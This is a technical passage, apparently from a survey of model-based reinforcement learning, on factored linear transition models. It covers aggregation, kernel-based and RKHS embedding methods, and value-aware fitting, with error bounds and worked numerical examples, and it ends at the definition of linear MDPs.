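When K has no negative entries, the average of the best scores is at least as large as the best average score. So if both factors consist of probabilities and their product is exact, averaging first never overestimates a value. The planner undervalues situations where the right action depends on the state, so it tends to avoid them. The two updates agree at V* if, for every row of K, one action is optimal in all the states that the row averages over. Grouping states by their optimal action would therefore avoid the error, but this requires knowing much about the optimal policy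 in advance.

Averaging first is cheaper because each round uses only short vectors and small matrices. Maximising first means visiting the underlying states in every round:

| Multiplications per round, with 10,000 states, 10 actions and k = 50 | |
|---|---|
| Average first | 25,000 |
| Maximise first | 5.5 million |
| Full model | 1 billion |

If each row of K averages over only 20 states, the planner needs scores for at most 1,000 states, and maximising first takes only about 500,000 multiplications. When a row covers a very large or infinite set of states, the planner can sample from that set, which introduces some random error.

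*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) describes a sampling algorithm of this type for hard aggregation. It draws one state at a time, finds the best one-step lookahead score in that state, and moves the value of the state's group a small step towards this score. The algorithm therefore maximises within each state first, and the many small steps then average the results over the group. With suitable step sizes, the group values converge to the maximise-first solution.

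Least-squares value iteration, a standard method for linear MDPs (where the transition probabilities are an exact product with a known left factor), also finds the largest predicted action value at each next state in the data before the regression averages these maxima. This is one reason such methods can be exact even though their right factor may average over any number of states.

### Soft aggregation

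Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1995), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, let each state s belong to several clusters, with a fixed probability P(x|s) for each cluster x. The agent observes the true state but stores action values only for clusters. While following some policy, it assigns each state it visits to a cluster drawn from P(x|s) and updates that cluster's values by Q-learning, which estimates action values from observed transitions.

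They prove that the cluster values converge to the solution of

Q(x,a) = Σ_s w(s|x) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_y D^a(s,y) max over a′ of Q(y,a′) ].

Here D^a(s,y) is the probability that, after taking action a in state s, the agent assigns the next state to cluster y. The weight w(s|x) is the share of visits to cluster x that occur in state s. If these weights form the rows of K and u(x) is the largest value of Q(x,a) over the actions a, this equation is the average-first equation for u. In the lottery with x1 and x2 in one cluster, both actions have a cluster value of 5.

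Singh and colleagues also choose actions differently, computing a state's action values as a weighted average of its clusters' action values, without a separate lookahead from that state. Since x1 and x2 belong to the same cluster, a and b have equal values in both states. An agent that always breaks the tie the same way earns 0.5 per step on average, so for this agent the lottery is worth about 5, and moving to the safe state is the right choice. With a factored linear model, the same compressed values lead to a mistake because the agent can act on more information than the planner took into account.

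Singh and colleagues point out that the weights w(s|x) and the values both depend on the policy that collected the data. With a separate value for every state, Q-learning converges to Q* under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state. With clusters, two such policies can produce different values and different greedy policies. This does not happen in the lottery, because it draws x1 and x2 equally often under every policy. But if 80 percent of the cluster's data came from x1, perhaps because the agent often restarted there, action a would appear to give an average reward of 0.8 and the cluster would appear to have a value of 8. The agent would then enter the lottery, take a in both states, and receive an average reward of only 0.5 per step. Entering would therefore have a value of 4.5, less than the 6.3 it could get from the safe state.

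### A bound with an extra term

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári extend their averaged policy bound to any linear K, for planners that average first. The price is an extra term that measures how far K is from commuting with maxima at the two value functions that matter. As before, μ is the distribution over which one averages the loss, η weights the entries of the short vector, ξ is the distribution for measuring the model's errors, and C is the concentrability coefficient. The bound is

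‖V* − V^π̂‖_μ ≤ ε1(V*) + min(ε1(V^π̂), ε2),

where

ε1(V) = γ‖(P − DK)V‖_μ + (Bγ/(1 − γ)) [ m(V) + γ‖K(P − DK)V‖_η ].

The new term at V* is

m(V*) = ‖KV* − max over a of KQ*(·,a)‖_η.

If K averages over states, KV* is the average value when the agent chooses the best action in each state. The second expression is the best average value when the agent must take the same action in all of these states for one step and can act optimally afterwards. So m(V*) is the average value lost by committing to one action for a single step. The term m(V^π̂) compares KV^π̂ with the average value of the actions the planner chose in the compressed space. If K selects single states, both terms are zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

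In the lottery, DK is exact, so only the new term remains. Choosing the best action in each state gives an average of 10, while taking the same action in every state gives (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, so m(V*) is 0.5. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying m(V*) is 9, so ε1(V*) is 4.5. The model policy would also earn 10 in the lottery, so ε1(V^π̂) is 4.5 as well, and the guarantee is 9.

The actual loss is at most 2.7 in any state, but neither half of the guarantee is too large for the distance it bounds:

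| State | V* | U* | V^π̂ | V* − U* | U* − V^π̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 9 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| x1 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each distance reaches 4.5 in x1 and x2, the most the bound allows. The two differences have opposite signs there and cancel, but the theorem adds their absolute values. From x0, only the first difference contributes to the loss, and other rewards can bring the loss close to 4.5. If the safe state gave a reward of 0.51 instead of 0.7, the agent would still choose it and lose 4.41.

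The definition of the remaining quantity, ε2, changes slightly when K averages, because U* is no longer a fixed point of the model's update LK. ε2 now measures the gap between the true expected next value of U* and the prediction D^a u* that the agent uses. In the lottery, U* averages 5.5 over the next states while the model predicts 5, so sampling next states after planning would reveal the gap of 0.5.

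Switching to the maximise-first update corrects the solution. Starting from 5, it raises the lottery's value to 5.5, 5.95, 6.36, 6.72 and 7.05. After five rounds the lottery is worth more than the safe state, and the agent makes the right choice. A planner could therefore use average-first rounds, which take less computation, for most of the planning and finish with a few maximise-first rounds.

Barreto and colleagues had already derived a bound that covers averaging for factors that consist of probabilities. It bounds the error in the value function, not the loss of the policy. One of its terms depends on how widely the rows of D spread their probability, and is determined by the row whose largest entry is smallest. If that entry is 0.5 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the term is 0.5/(1 − γ)², or 50 at γ = 0.9, although no value can then exceed 10. In the lottery this term is zero, because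 every row of D contains a single 1. The error appears instead in another term, which measures how well D can reproduce the rewards from k compressed ones. Action a gives a reward of 1 in x1 and 0 in x2, but D has the same row for both, so one of the two rewards must be off by at least 0.5, which adds at least 5 to the bound at γ = 0.9.

### Semi-linear models

*Toward Practical Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ávila Pires, 2016) separates two roles of K that the earlier analysis had combined. The planner uses K to compute KD^a and Kr^a. The error analysis also uses K to compare the product DK with P, but DK is not used to compute the policy. The analysis can therefore replace K with a different map, which need not be linear.

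The thesis calls the result a factored semi-linear model. It has three parts: the linear left factor D, the linear compression K that the planner uses, and a possibly non-linear right factor F that appears only in the bounds. K may also differ from one action to another. Since F can send V* to any short vector w, the supremum-norm version of the bound holds for every choice of w:

‖V* − U*‖ ≤ γ‖PV* − Dw‖ + (Bγ²/(1 − γ)) ‖K(PV* − Dw)‖ + (Bγ/(1 − γ)) ‖w − max over a of KQ*(·,a)‖.

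Choosing w = KV* gives the same ε1(V*) as before, with the extra term m(V*) at the end. Another w may give a smaller bound, and the w used for V^π̂ can be different. Setting w equal to the maximum inside the last term makes that term zero, but the first two terms may then grow.

In the lottery, w = (10, 7) makes the first two terms zero and the last one 4.5. With w = (9.5, 7), the last term is zero and the first two are 0.45 and 4.05, which also sum to 4.5. No choice of w can give a smaller bound, since the true distance between V* and U* is 4.5. So the extra freedom can tighten a loose bound, but it does not change u* or the policy. Ávila Pires describes the generalisation as mild and knows of no planning method that uses a non-linear right factor.

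The thesis also gives a much simpler inequality:

‖V* − U*‖ ≤ γ‖PV* − Du*‖.

The inequality holds because V* and U* both come from one step of lookahead with the same rewards and differ only in their predictions of the next value. In the lottery, the true next value is 10 and the prediction is 5, so the error is 5, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The inequality has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) only because u* already includes the effect of repeated errors. It is mainly useful as a target for model fitting, where D should turn the compressed solution into accurate predictions of PV*.

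### Weights that depend on the policy

When K averages over groups, one also has to choose the weights. Van Roy shows that this choice can determine whether the loss grows like 1/(1 − γ)² or only like 1/(1 − γ).

Van Roy considers hard aggregation in a finite MDP where the agent can reach every state from every other. The analysis uses costs, but the results are the same for rewards. D is exact, meaning that its entries are the true probabilities of moving into each group. The planner maximises before taking a weighted average within each group, so the lottery's problem does not arise. The only error comes from approximating V* with a single value for all states in a group. Let δ be the smallest error in the supremum norm that any such approximation can achieve. It equals half the largest difference between the optimal values of two states in the same group.

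If the weights are fixed and every group gets some weight, the approximate values are within 2δ/(1 − γ) of V*. This is because averaging V* within groups changes it by at most 2δ, and a round of value iteration followed by averaging shrinks distances by a factor of γ. The greedy policy's loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error in the values, which gives a bound of 4γδ/(1 − γ)².

In this setting δ stays bounded as γ approaches 1, so it does not contribute another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The optimal value of every state grows in this limit, but the growing part is the same for all states because each can reach all the others. An approximation that is constant within groups can therefore match the growing part exactly.

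Van Roy instead weights each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run under the greedy policy from the approximation. This definition is circular because the weights determine the values, which determine the policy, which determines the weights. If a consistent solution exists and the policy visits every group, the policy's average loss over the states it visits is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ).

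| Weights | Loss measured | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed weights | in the worst state | 360δ | 39,600δ |
| Long-run visits of the resulting policy | on average over its visits | 18δ | 198δ |

The two rows measure the loss differently, but Van Roy shows that this matters little when γ is close to 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the same number in every state, which is the difference in average reward per step between the optimal policy and the greedy one.

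The proof uses the usual split of the loss at the expanded solution U*, here the result of one lookahead step from the group values. Let d be the policy's long-run visit distribution. Averaging U* within groups with weights from d gives the group values and leaves the overall average under d unchanged. One step of the policy also leaves d unchanged. So if A is the average of U* under d, and ρ is the policy's average reward per step, then

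A = ρ + γA, and hence A = ρ/(1 − γ).

This equals the average of V^π̂ under d. The model's values may be wrong in individual states, but their average equals that of the policy's true values. The average of U* − V^π̂ is therefore zero, and only V* − U* remains. One step of lookahead multiplies the error in the group values by γ, which gives 2γδ/(1 − γ).

### What fixed weights can do

Van Roy's counterexample shows that fixed weights can actually incur the squared factor. It has 2,000 numbered states, with the odd ones in one group and the even ones in another. In state 1 the agent stays put and receives a reward of 0. In state 2 it can move to state 1 with a reward of 0 or stay with a reward of −35. The remaining odd states each give a reward of −2 and lead to state 1, and the remaining even states each give a reward of 2 and lead to state 2. There is also a tiny probability of random moves,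 which makes every state reachable but is not included in the following numbers.

The best policy moves from state 2 to state 1 and never pays the fee. Optimal values are 0 in states 1 and 2, −2 in the other odd states and 2 in the other even states. Values within a group differ by at most 2, so δ is 1.

With equal weights, 999 of the 1,000 states in the odd group have a reward of −2, and all of them lead back into the odd group. The group's value v therefore solves approximately v = −2 + 0.9v, which gives −20. In reality, the agent receives the −2 once and then stays in state 1 with a reward of 0. In the same way, the even group gets a value of nearly 20. In state 2, the estimated value is then about −18 for moving and about −35 + 18 = −17 for staying, so the agent stays and receives −35 at every step. Its total loss is 350, close to the limit of 360, even though the optimal value of every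 state is between −2 and 2.

The weights that Van Roy proposes remove the error. The agent spends almost all its time in states 1 and 2, whatever it does in state 2, so nearly all the weight in the odd group falls on state 1 and nearly all the weight in the even group falls on state 2. Both groups then have a value of about 0 and staying in state 2 scores −35, so the agent moves to state 1.

Van Roy warns that weights consistent with the policy need not exist, because changing the weights can switch the policy, which changes the weights again. A solution is guaranteed to exist if the agent randomises its decisions, trying every action some of the time and better-scoring actions more often. If the randomisation loses at most ε in any one-step lookahead, the bound becomes (2γδ + ε)/(1 − γ). In 2006, Van Roy knew of no algorithm that was certain to find this solution for a broad class of problems.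 A version of temporal-difference learning, which updates values along a simulated path of the current policy, uses the right weights because it visits states as often as the policy does. If it converges, its limit satisfies the stronger bound, but it may not converge.

### Does the gain carry over to other factored models?

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári left open whether policy-dependent weights always improve their bound in the same way. They do in Van Roy's counterexample, where ε1 grows only like 1/(1 − γ) when K is built from the model policy's own visits. A general proof would have to handle two differences from Van Roy's setting. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári's planner averages first, so the loss from committing to one action enters the bound. Their D can also be inexact, whereas aggregation with known transition probabilities makes it exact.

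Part of Van Roy's argument extends to other factored models. The average of U* − V^π̂ over the policy's visits is zero whenever the model's prediction errors at U* cancel along the policy's own path, which can happen in any factored model. But the bound on V* − U* also relies on the fact that averaging within groups never increases the largest difference between two value functions. Least-squares projections onto general features can increase it, even when weighted by the policy's own visits. Van Roy therefore left the case of general linear approximations open.

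## How are the factors learned from data, and how good are the resulting policies?

In the examples so far, D and K were known. A learning agent starts with only observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Several methods build D and K from these transitions, once someone has chosen features, a measure of similarity between states, or a set of reference states.

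### Predicting from similar transitions

Kernel-based reinforcement learning, which Ormoneit and Sen introduced in 2002, needs no fitting step. To predict the effect of action a in state s, it takes the observed transitions under a and weights each one by how close its starting state is to s. The weights come from a kernel, a function that decreases with distance, and are scaled to sum to one. With these weights, the method averages the observed rewards to predict the reward, and averages the values of the next states to predict the next value.

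In this model, K gives the values of all the sampled next states. The row of D^a for state s contains the weights, with zeros for transitions under other actions.

Suppose a state is a position on a line and the only action moves the agent 0.1 to the right. The data contain two transitions, from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.7, and the kernel is exp(−(distance/0.4)²). The two starting points are 0.1 and 0.3 away from position 0.3, which gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the value of a state is ten times its position, the predicted next value is 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 7, or about 4.5. The true next value is 4. Reducing the kernel's width from 0.4 to 0.1 puts nearly all the weight on the nearer transition and lowers the prediction to 3.0. A narrow kernel becomes accurate only when the data include transitions close to every state of interest.

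The rows of D are probabilities and K evaluates functions at single states, so the compressed solution always exists and the policy bounds apply. Ormoneit and Sen proved that the method is consistent. In Barreto and colleagues' restatement, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero if the number of transitions grows for every action and the kernel's width shrinks at a suitable rate. The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth and that the sampled transitions start from states drawn uniformly from the whole state space. This last condition rarely holds when an agent gathers data by acting.

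The drawback is that the "short" vector has one entry for every observed transition. One round of planning takes about 100 million multiplications with 10,000 transitions and about a trillion with a million.

### Stochastic factorisation

Barreto and colleagues compress this model a second time. They choose m representative states, such as the centres of clusters of sampled next states, and use kernels to build two factors. Each row of the right factor K^a corresponds to a representative state and contains the weights of the observed transitions under action a that started near it. Each row of the left factor D, which all actions share, corresponds to a sampled next state and contains the weights of the representative states near it.

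The product DK^a approximates the large kernel-based table, and planning again uses the small swapped product, K^aD. A move in this m × m table starts at a representative state, follows an observed transition that began nearby, and ends at a representative state near where that transition ended. All the information about actions is therefore in K^a, and D only interpolates. Giving each action its own D by the original kernel logic would require every action to have observed transitions that end exactly at each representative state.

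The time to build the small model grows linearly with the number of transitions, n. With 10,000 transitions, four actions and 100 representative states, a round of planning takes 40,000 multiplications instead of 100 million.

The model can also absorb data in batches. Each entry of K^aD is a weighted average over transitions, so the program needs to store only the current average p and the total weight w behind it. If a new batch adds weight w′ and a weighted sum b, the new entry is

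(wp + b) / (w + w′).

The program can then discard the batch, and the result is the same as if it had processed all the data at once.

If every sampled next state is close enough to a representative state, narrowing the kernel behind D brings the compressed model's value function as close as desired to that of the uncompressed kernel-based model. Each row of D then puts almost all its weight on the nearest representative state, whose transition weights are almost the same as those of the sampled state. But with a fixed number of representative states, some sampled states may be too far from all of them, and narrowing the kernel can then make the approximation worse. A guarantee of closeness to the true optimal values also requires Ormoneit and Sen's theorem.

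### Experiments with stochastic factorisation

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in 2014 on simulated control problems, averaging results over 50 runs. In a small navigation task with 8,000 transitions, a model with 100 representative states performed essentially as well as the full kernel-based model and used 99.58 percent fewer operations. For both methods, they reported results for the kernel widths that gave the highest average return, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

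The pole-balancing tasks are harder. A cart must keep one, two or three poles upright for 3,000 steps, starting from many different tilts. The main baselines were least-squares policy iteration, which fits a linear action-value function to each successive policy, and fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits the action values with an ensemble of decision trees.

| Task | Transitions | Representative states | Success rate | Comparison |
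|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | not stated here | 30 | 90% | least-squares policy iteration: at most 60% |
| Two poles | 1 million | 200 | over 80% | full kernel-based model: estimated at over 6 months of computing |
| Three poles | 10 million | 200 at first, then growing | about 80% | fitted Q-iteration with 1 million transitions: under 55% |

The two-pole policy took less than seven minutes to compute, and the three-pole policy less than twenty. In the three-pole comparison, the compressed model used ten times as much data as fitted Q-iteration. When fitted Q-iteration received the same amount in ten successive batches, one version improved considerably but still did worse than the compressed model, and another declined.

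The advantage was smaller in two medical simulations. In one, the agent schedules two types of HIV drugs. A single compressed model, with 10,000 representative states built from 60,000 transitions, ran 20 times faster than the best version of fitted Q-iteration but did not match its performance. Choosing each action by a vote among 15 compressed models gave better results than fitted Q-iteration. In the other simulation, the agent chooses when to stimulate brain tissue to suppress epileptic seizures. The compressed model produced better policies than stimulation at 1 Hz, the most efficient fixed rate in the clinical literature at the time. Fitted Q-iteration also beat the fixed rate but took at least 100 times as long as the compressed model.

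The epilepsy model needed 50,000 representative states for 500,000 transitions, a tenfold reduction, while the two-pole model reduced the data by a factor of 5,000. Barreto and colleagues attribute such differences to the smoothness of the dynamics. When nearby states lead to nearby next states, a few representatives can replace many samples. Rougher dynamics require narrower kernels and more representatives.

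They also tested the method while the agent was still learning. In a helicopter simulation with 12 state variables, an agent using a model with 500 representative states kept the helicopter hovering for about 2.25 times as many steps as one using SARSA, which updates action values directly without a model. The result is more convincing because they had tuned the set of 256 available actions to suit SARSA.

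### Kernel embeddings of transitions

A weighted average with positive weights can never predict a value outside the range of the sampled ones. Grünewälder, Lever and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling transition dynamics in MDPs with RKHS embeddings*, replace the average with a regression. K again reads the n sampled next states, but the row of D for state s and action a is now

α(s,a) = (G + λnI)⁻¹ g(s,a),

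where G contains the kernel values between all pairs of sampled state-action pairs, and g(s,a) contains those between the samples and (s,a). The number λ is a penalty that limits overfitting. The weights in α do not depend on the value function, so one fit gives predictions for every V.

In the example with two transitions on a line, setting λn to 0.1 gives the following predictions.

| Position | Weights in the kernel average | Prediction | Weights in the regression | Prediction | True next value |
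|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62, 0.38 | 4.5 | 0.77, 0.26 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.76, −0.16 | 1.2 | 1 |

The regression does much better at position 0, which lies outside the data, because a negative weight lets it extrapolate. But the weights are no longer probabilities, so the model is a pseudo-MDP and planning may diverge. In their theory, Grünewälder and colleagues divide each row of weights by the sum of its absolute values, which makes the planning update a γ-contraction. Their published algorithm uses the unscaled weights, so the contraction argument doesn't apply to it.

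The term "embedding" comes from the theory of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (RKHS). A kernel on the states defines an RKHS, a space of functions in which a smaller norm means, roughly, a smoother function. For any function V in this space, the expected value of V at the next state is the inner product of V with an element μ(s,a), which represents the distribution of next states. The method learns the transitions by estimating μ, so it doesn't need to estimate a probability density or compute an integral.

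For the policy after κ rounds of value iteration from V₀, their theorem bounds the loss by

(2γ/(1 − γ)²) × [γ^κ ‖V₁ − V₀‖ + 2‖V* − Ṽ‖ + ε‖Ṽ‖_RKHS],

where V₁ is the result of the first round, Ṽ is any function in the space, and ε is the largest error in the estimated embeddings. The first term vanishes with more planning. The second is small if the space contains a good approximation to V*, and the third is small if that approximation is smooth and there are enough data. When the number of states is finite and the kernel is strictly positive definite, the loss goes to zero as data and planning increase, provided that the technical conditions for learning the embeddings hold.

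The bound on ε is of order λ^(1/2) + λ^(−3/2) n^(−1/2). The best choice of λ is proportional to n^(−1/4), which gives a rate of n^(−1/8). Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as much data. The rate doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but it holds under the assumption that expected next values vary smoothly with the current state and action.

The later theory of factored linear models improves the other part of the guarantee. After rescaling, K evaluates functions at single states, and the absolute values in each row of D sum to at most 1. The bound with the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) therefore applies to this model, with the prediction error measured at the model's own solution U*.

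Fitting the regression takes on the order of n³ operations, and each round of planning takes n²A. In a 50-by-50 room with four actions, the method essentially learned the task from 5,000 random transitions, although the room has 10,000 state-action pairs. In a pendulum task, it estimated values 50 to 110 times faster than an earlier nonparametric method that relies on numerical integration. In a third experiment, which used camera images from two connected rooms, the policy after 4,000 samples was nearly perfect in the room with the goal but worse near the corridor, where images from different places look alike.

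### Smaller embeddings and recent successors

Planning with all n sampled next states takes a lot of computation. *Compressed Conditional Mean Embeddings for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reduces their number and speeds up the regression. The value at one next state is often close to a weighted sum of the values at a few others, so the method keeps a selected subset and approximates the rest. If this approximation is off by at most δ for every function of RKHS norm 1, and the absolute weights in a row of D sum to at most 1, then replacing all the sampled values by their approximations changes that row's prediction for V by at most δ‖V‖_RKHS. K then evaluates V only at the selected states.

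To speed up the regression, the same 2016 work adds kernel features greedily instead of using one for every sample. Lever, Stafford and Shawe-Taylor (2014), in *Learning Transition Dynamics in MDPs with Online Regression and Greedy Feature Selection*, had already built such a feature set as the data arrived. The 2016 method outperformed earlier methods of this class on a range of problems.

The thesis *Improving the Practicality of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tries several other ways to reduce computation. Its version with a fixed set of parameters requires less computation, but planning with it oscillated between policies until a more cautious policy update damped the changes. A neural version keeps the contraction property by ending in a sparse softmax, a layer whose outputs are non-negative and sum to one. It also removes units to keep the model small.

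More recent work has turned to data that arrive one transition at a time. *Compressed Online Learning of Conditional Mean Embedding* (2024) updates and compresses the embedding after each observation and gives an error guarantee for a finite number of samples. Novelli, Pratticò and colleagues (2024), in *Operator World Models for Reinforcement Learning*, combine a learned embedding with gradual policy updates and prove convergence to an optimal policy. For a fixed policy π, the compressed values have the closed form

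u = (I − γKD^π)⁻¹ Kr^π,

where D^π and r^π contain the rows and rewards for π's actions. This formula involves no maximum over actions, so the evaluation is free of the error that arises when a planner averages over states before choosing an action.

*Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) embeds the distribution of total returns instead of the next state. The resulting model can estimate both the average outcome and the chance of a very bad one, and can handle several kinds of reward at once. The method has a fixed-point guarantee and finite-sample error bounds, and the paper's examples include a hotel-search application. The method evaluates a given policy but does not search for a better one.

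### Least squares and the row-sum constraint

Yao and colleagues derive a finite-dimensional version of the embedding model from ordinary regression. Each state-action pair has a vector ψ(s,a) of d features, and Ψ contains the feature vectors of the n samples as rows. The predicted next value from (s,a) is

Σ V(s′_i) π_i(s,a), with π(s,a) = Fψ(s,a) and F = Ψ(ΨᵀΨ)†,

where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when the features are redundant. K reads the sampled next states, and π(s,a) is the row of D. The same prediction can also pass through only d numbers, the regression coefficients FᵀV. A round that computes the coefficients first takes about nd(A + 1) multiplications instead of n²A. With 2,000 samples, 30 features and three actions, this is 240,000 instead of 12 million.

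Their two-state problem, in which planning with the fitted model diverges, shows how such a fit can fail the row-sum test. Action a1 moves the agent to the other state, and a2 keeps it in the same state. Arriving in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and arriving in state 2 earns nothing. At γ = 0.9, both states therefore have an optimal value of 10. Each action has a single feature, the state number, 1 or 2. In the data, a1 is used nine times in state 1 and once in state 2, while a2 is used once in state 1 and nine times in state 2.

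For a1, the regression fits a line through the origin and predicts a next value of

(state number) × (2V(1) + 9V(2)) / 13.

From state 2 this is 0.31V(1) + 1.38V(2), although the true next value is V(1). The weight on V(2) is large because most of the data come from state 1, where the next state is 2, and the line doubles that prediction for state 2. The weights sum to 1.69. After discounting, the weight on V(2) is still 1.25, so each round of planning adds 1.25 times the previous value of state 2 to its new value. If planning starts at zero and uses the true rewards, the value of state 2 goes through 1, 2.5, 4.5, 7.3, 10.9 and 16.0, and later grows by 38 percent per round.

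One remedy is to rescale the rows after fitting, as Grünewälder and colleagues do. Yao and colleagues instead include the restriction in the fit:

minimise ‖ΨFᵀ − I‖² subject to Σ_j |π_j(s′_i, a)| ≤ 1 for every sampled next state s′_i and action a.

The squared norm here is the sum of all squared entries. The objective asks each sample's row to put a weight of 1 on its own next state and 0 on all others. Both remedies work in the example:

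| Fit | Weights of V(1) and V(2) for a1 in state 2 | Planned values of states 1 and 2 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.31, 1.38 | grow without limit | none |
| Least squares, then rescaled | 0.18, 0.82 | 10, 10 | optimal |
| Constrained | 0.24, 0.76 | 3.4, 5.5 | optimal |

Rescaling gives the exact values here only because both states are worth 10, so any weights that sum to one give the correct value. The constrained fit underestimates the values because it still forces each line through the origin, which makes the weights in state 1 sum to only one half.

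### The cart-pole test

Yao and colleagues compared the two remedies in 2014 on a cart that must keep a pole above the horizontal. The agent observes the pole's angle and angular velocity and either pushes the cart left or right with 50 newtons or doesn't push, while random noise disturbs the force. In each of 30 independent trials, they collected episodes with random actions, fitted both models to the same data, and tested each policy 100 times for up to 3,000 steps. The constrained model's policy kept the pole up substantially longer than the rescaled model's. Fitting the constrained model took more computation, with 30 iterations of its solver taking 318 seconds on a desktop computer.

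Neither model performed well with nine bell-shaped features and a constant, but both improved after the researchers divided the state space into a grid and gave each cell its own features. They attribute the difference to how closely ΨFᵀ resembled the identity matrix.

However, the size of the error in the objective is a poor measure of feature quality. In an unconstrained least-squares fit, ΨFᵀ is a projection, and ‖ΨFᵀ − I‖² equals n minus the number of independent features. With about 1,300 samples and ten features for each of three actions, this error is at least 1,270, however well the features suit the problem. The objective gives equal weight to every possible value function on the sampled states, and no small set of features can represent them all. The quality of the policy depends on how well the features predict the few value functions that planning uses.

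### What should the fit minimise?

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 10 with probability 0.4. A third state is worth 4, but the action never leads there. If a model can predict only one next state, predicting the third state gives the correct expected value of 4, while predicting the most frequent next state, which is the natural choice, gives 0.

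Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into the fit. For each state and action, their loss is the square of

max over V in F of |(PV)(s,a) − (P̂V)(s,a)|,

where P̂ is the fitted model and F is a family of functions that should contain the value functions of interest. They average this loss over the data. The usual alternative, maximum likelihood, tries to match the whole distribution of next states. A perfect match also predicts all values correctly, so the two approaches differ mainly when the model cannot represent the true transitions.

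If F contains the functions θ·φ(s) with ‖θ‖ at most 1, the maximum is the distance between the true and predicted average features of the next state. For an RKHS, it is the distance between the true and estimated embeddings. Kernel embeddings therefore already minimise a loss of this kind. Grünewälder, Lever and colleagues show in *Conditional mean embeddings as regressors* that these embeddings solve a regression with a squared loss and a penalty. Choosing the kernel on next states amounts to choosing F.

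The choice of value functions in the loss makes no difference to an unconstrained linear fit. As Yao and colleagues point out, the least-squares model gives the best linear prediction for every V at once, because the regression coefficients for one function do not limit those for another. A fit designed for a single V would therefore make the same predictions for that V. The choice matters when fitting one function better can mean fitting another worse, as happens under the row-sum constraint or in a model with limited flexibility.

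### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are interchangeable for planning. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if one update of any of these functions under any of these policies gives the same result in both. Larger sets leave fewer models equivalent to the true one, and if the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model remains.

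A factored linear model can make exact predictions for a limited set of functions even if P has full rank. Suppose the set consists of weighted sums of k independent basis functions. One can always find k states and rearrange the basis so that each basis function is 1 at one of these states and 0 at the others. Let K map each function to its values at these k states, and let D contain the true expected next value of each basis function. The product DK then gives the exact expected next value of every function in the set. But an update can produce a function outside the set, so exact predictions for one update don't guarantee a good plan.

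If the set contains V*, a single number can be enough. For the rover that chooses between shade and sun, V* is 9 and 10. Let K read only the value u of the sun, and let D contain the true expected next value under V*, divided by 10:

| State and action | Reward | D | Score at u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade, stay | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Shade, move | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Sun, stay | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Sun, move | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

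Planning with u ← max(1 + 0.9u, 0.81u) converges to 10, and every score equals the true Q*. The same construction works in any finite MDP whose optimal values are non-negative and not all zero, provided K reads a state with the highest value. All entries of D then lie between 0 and 1, so the update is a contraction. A one-dimensional model can therefore give an optimal policy in a problem of any size.

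Building this model requires V*, which planning is supposed to find. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) avoids this circularity by fitting the model to the current value function, updating the value function once, and fitting the model again to the result. Each round can add a new error, as in approximate dynamic programming. Using a family F avoids the repeated fitting but requires guessing in advance what kind of function V* is.

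A model fitted to one value function can also fail when the task changes. Suppose staying in the shade now earns 1.2 instead of 0.5. The best policy in the sun is to move to the shade, which is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The one-number model still scores moving at 8.1 and staying at 10, so the rover stays in the sun and loses 0.8. The true transition table would give the right plan for any rewards. One remedy is to enlarge the set of functions to cover the expected tasks, but this requires a larger model.

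Another objection concerns models that sample next states at random. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, popularized training a model by comparing the values it predicts with values observed later. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker et al., 2025) shows that losses of this kind, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function.

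The example with values 0, 10 and 4 shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the value of a next state drawn from the model and the value of the observed one. The true probabilities have an expected loss of 48, because the two draws often differ. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 has an expected loss of only 24. Minimising this loss therefore selects the wrong model, which will fail as soon as the value of the third state changes.

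Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections. They find that models that predict a single outcome can be enough for accurate values, though correctly trained random models still have an advantage. Averaging the predicted value over the model's possible next states before taking the difference also removes the bias in the example, since both models then have a loss of 24. Factored linear models do this averaging automatically, because D^a u is already an expected value.

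## When can transitions be described by a few features?

The one-number rover model gave the right policy for one set of rewards but failed when the rewards changed, because it was exact only for the original V*. A factored linear model that is exact for every value function must reproduce the transition probabilities, so the true probabilities must factor through a small space.

### Linear MDPs

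Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define a linear MDP by two conditions. Each state and action has a list φ(s,a) of d features, and

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′) and r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ.

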